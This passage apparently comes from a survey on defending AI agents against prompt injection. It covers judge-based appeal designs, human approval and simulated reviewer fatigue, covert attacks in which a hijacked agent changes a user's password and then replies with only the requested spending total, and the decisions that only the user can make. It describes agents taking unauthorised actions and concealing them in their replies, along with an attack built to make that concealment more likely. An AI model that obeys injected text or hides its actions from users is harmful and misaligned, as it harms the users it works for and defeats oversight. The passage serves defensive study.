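A fooled judge then can't let through anything that the rules forbid. It may still cause trouble by blocking legitimate calls. Alternatively, the judge can hear appeals against refusals:

Run = R or (E and J)

E means the call is eligible for appeal. A fooled judge can now cause harm, but only through eligible calls. For example, a developer can make payments to new accounts ineligible while letting the judge approve some meeting invitations.

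SPILLWAY uses its judge for appeals of refused calls. The judge can restore a call only if it finds both that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content. A missing answer on either counts as no. The judge never considers a recipient whose address appears in text that the filter has removed, or a request to give a new person access to a workspace. It still makes mistakes, but Lim and colleagues can state in advance which refused calls it can restore.

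*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a more central role. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it may need next. Before a call runs, the system looks for outside text that may have led the agent to an unexpected tool or supplied one of the call's arguments. A second model then checks whether that text contains an injected instruction. If it does, the system hides the text and has the agent choose again. Otherwise, the call runs.

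ActGuard disrupts the agent's work less than a system that withholds whole documents, and the researchers report low attack success with little loss of useful work. But the judge has to read the attacker's text, which could fool it too. Because the judge looks for instructions, it would probably also miss an altered invoice. It would be harder to manipulate if it saw only a short description of the call, as Xiang and colleagues propose for their approver.

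Using the same model as both agent and judge adds another weakness, since text that fools one may well fool the other.

### What human approval adds

A person can recognise an odd request that no rule covers, but only if they can see what the agent is about to do. If the question is "Allow the agent to send an email?", a user who asked for an email will say yes. The harness should use the call and its own records to show the exact recipient, the attachment and the source of each. If it shows only the model's explanation, the agent may repeat the attacker's false information to the user, as happened with the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked.

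An approval should also cover no more than the user has seen. The design by Bouras and colleagues lets a user approve one permission that the original policy lacked, and the model can't approve its own request. The researchers turned this feature off for their tests and didn't measure how long people took to decide or what they chose.

Aljumaily and colleagues studied tired reviewers, but only in a simulation. Their imaginary reviewer has this chance of catching a harmful call:

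0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts plus the requests already made in the current run. When L is 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful calls at first, but only 36% when k reaches ten. The researchers chose these numbers and didn't measure them in people.

In a simulation where a fully compromised model kept asking for approval and no monitor blocked anything first, the reviewer eventually let through a severe action in every run. Even a reviewer who never got tired did so in 92.6% of runs. This is because someone who catches 90% of harmful requests has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of missing at least one of 25.

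A fixed limit on the number of requests helped in the simulation. After the limit, the harness refused any further request without asking:

| Requests allowed per run | Simulated runs with a severe harmful action | Simulated ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A limit would also let an attacker use up the requests the agent needs for legitimate work, but a stalled task usually does less harm than a wrong payment.

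The simulated reviewer was more useful behind a task-bound monitor. Asking for approval of only the most dangerous actions added no protection, because the monitor had already blocked all the harmful ones. Asking about any change the agent wanted to make after reading outside text reduced the share of runs with a successful attack from 23.1% to 8.7%, and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise a false report, which a person with no access to the pressure gauge could not do.

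Aljumaily and colleagues cite some evidence from a similar job, a study in which security analysts described burnout and the burden of checking alarms. The simulated rates still shouldn't guide a company's choice of limit. The company would learn more by occasionally including a harmless test request that users ought to refuse and counting how many approve it.

### When the agent's reply hides the attack

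A user who approved nothing might still expect the agent's final message to reveal an unwanted action. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined when it does. In one of their examples, a user asks how much they spent in March, and a bank record contains a planted request to change the user's password. The agent changes the password, then gives the user the correct total with no sign that it did anything else.

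Lee and colleagues call this a covert success. In an overt success, the final reply reveals the attacker's action. The usual attack success rate is the sum of the two:

Attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

One study examined 2,087 successful attacks on agents running on four models. In 70.92% of the overt cases, the agent stopped as soon as it had done what the attacker wanted. In 67.70% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task before stopping. The researchers think the reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. A normal answer to the user's question can therefore hide an attack, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

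The researchers also designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task after the harmful call. On AgentDojo, it raised the covert success rate by 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points over the strongest earlier attack, depending on the model. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply disclosed the attack, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of a second model and of people. The study didn't test whether real users would notice the disclosure in an overt reply, so they may miss even an overt attack.

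The harness records every call it runs, so it can list the messages sent, files changed and payments made next to the model's answer. Users can then see what the agent did without relying on the agent's own description. A user who sees an unexpected password change can act quickly. But the list may come too late for a payment or a leaked report, so the harness needs to get the user's approval before it runs those calls.

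### What only a person can settle

Suppose a user asks an agent to "sort out the supplier emails", and one email contains a request to pay the next invoice into a new account. The first question is whether the user meant the agent to pay invoices at all. Only the user can answer that, because the inbox doesn't contain the answer and another model's answer would be a guess.

The second question is whether the new account belongs to the supplier. Answering it requires an independent check, such as calling the supplier's known number. A harness that asks "Pay this new account?" and accepts a quick yes treats approval of the payment as confirmation that the account is the supplier's.

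People also have to decide whether to make an exception to a policy. If the agent needs to share a confidential budget with an outside auditor, ordinary code can detect that the auditor isn't on the list of permitted readers. But whoever is responsible for the budget has to decide whether to add the auditor, and that person may not be the one using the agent.

The harness can show the user some of these questions before the agent opens any email. The user could specify whether "sort out" includes paying invoices, up to what amount, and whether the agent may pay accounts that aren't in the supplier register. At that point no outsider has had a chance to influence the wording of the questions, and the monitor can enforce the answers for the rest of the task.
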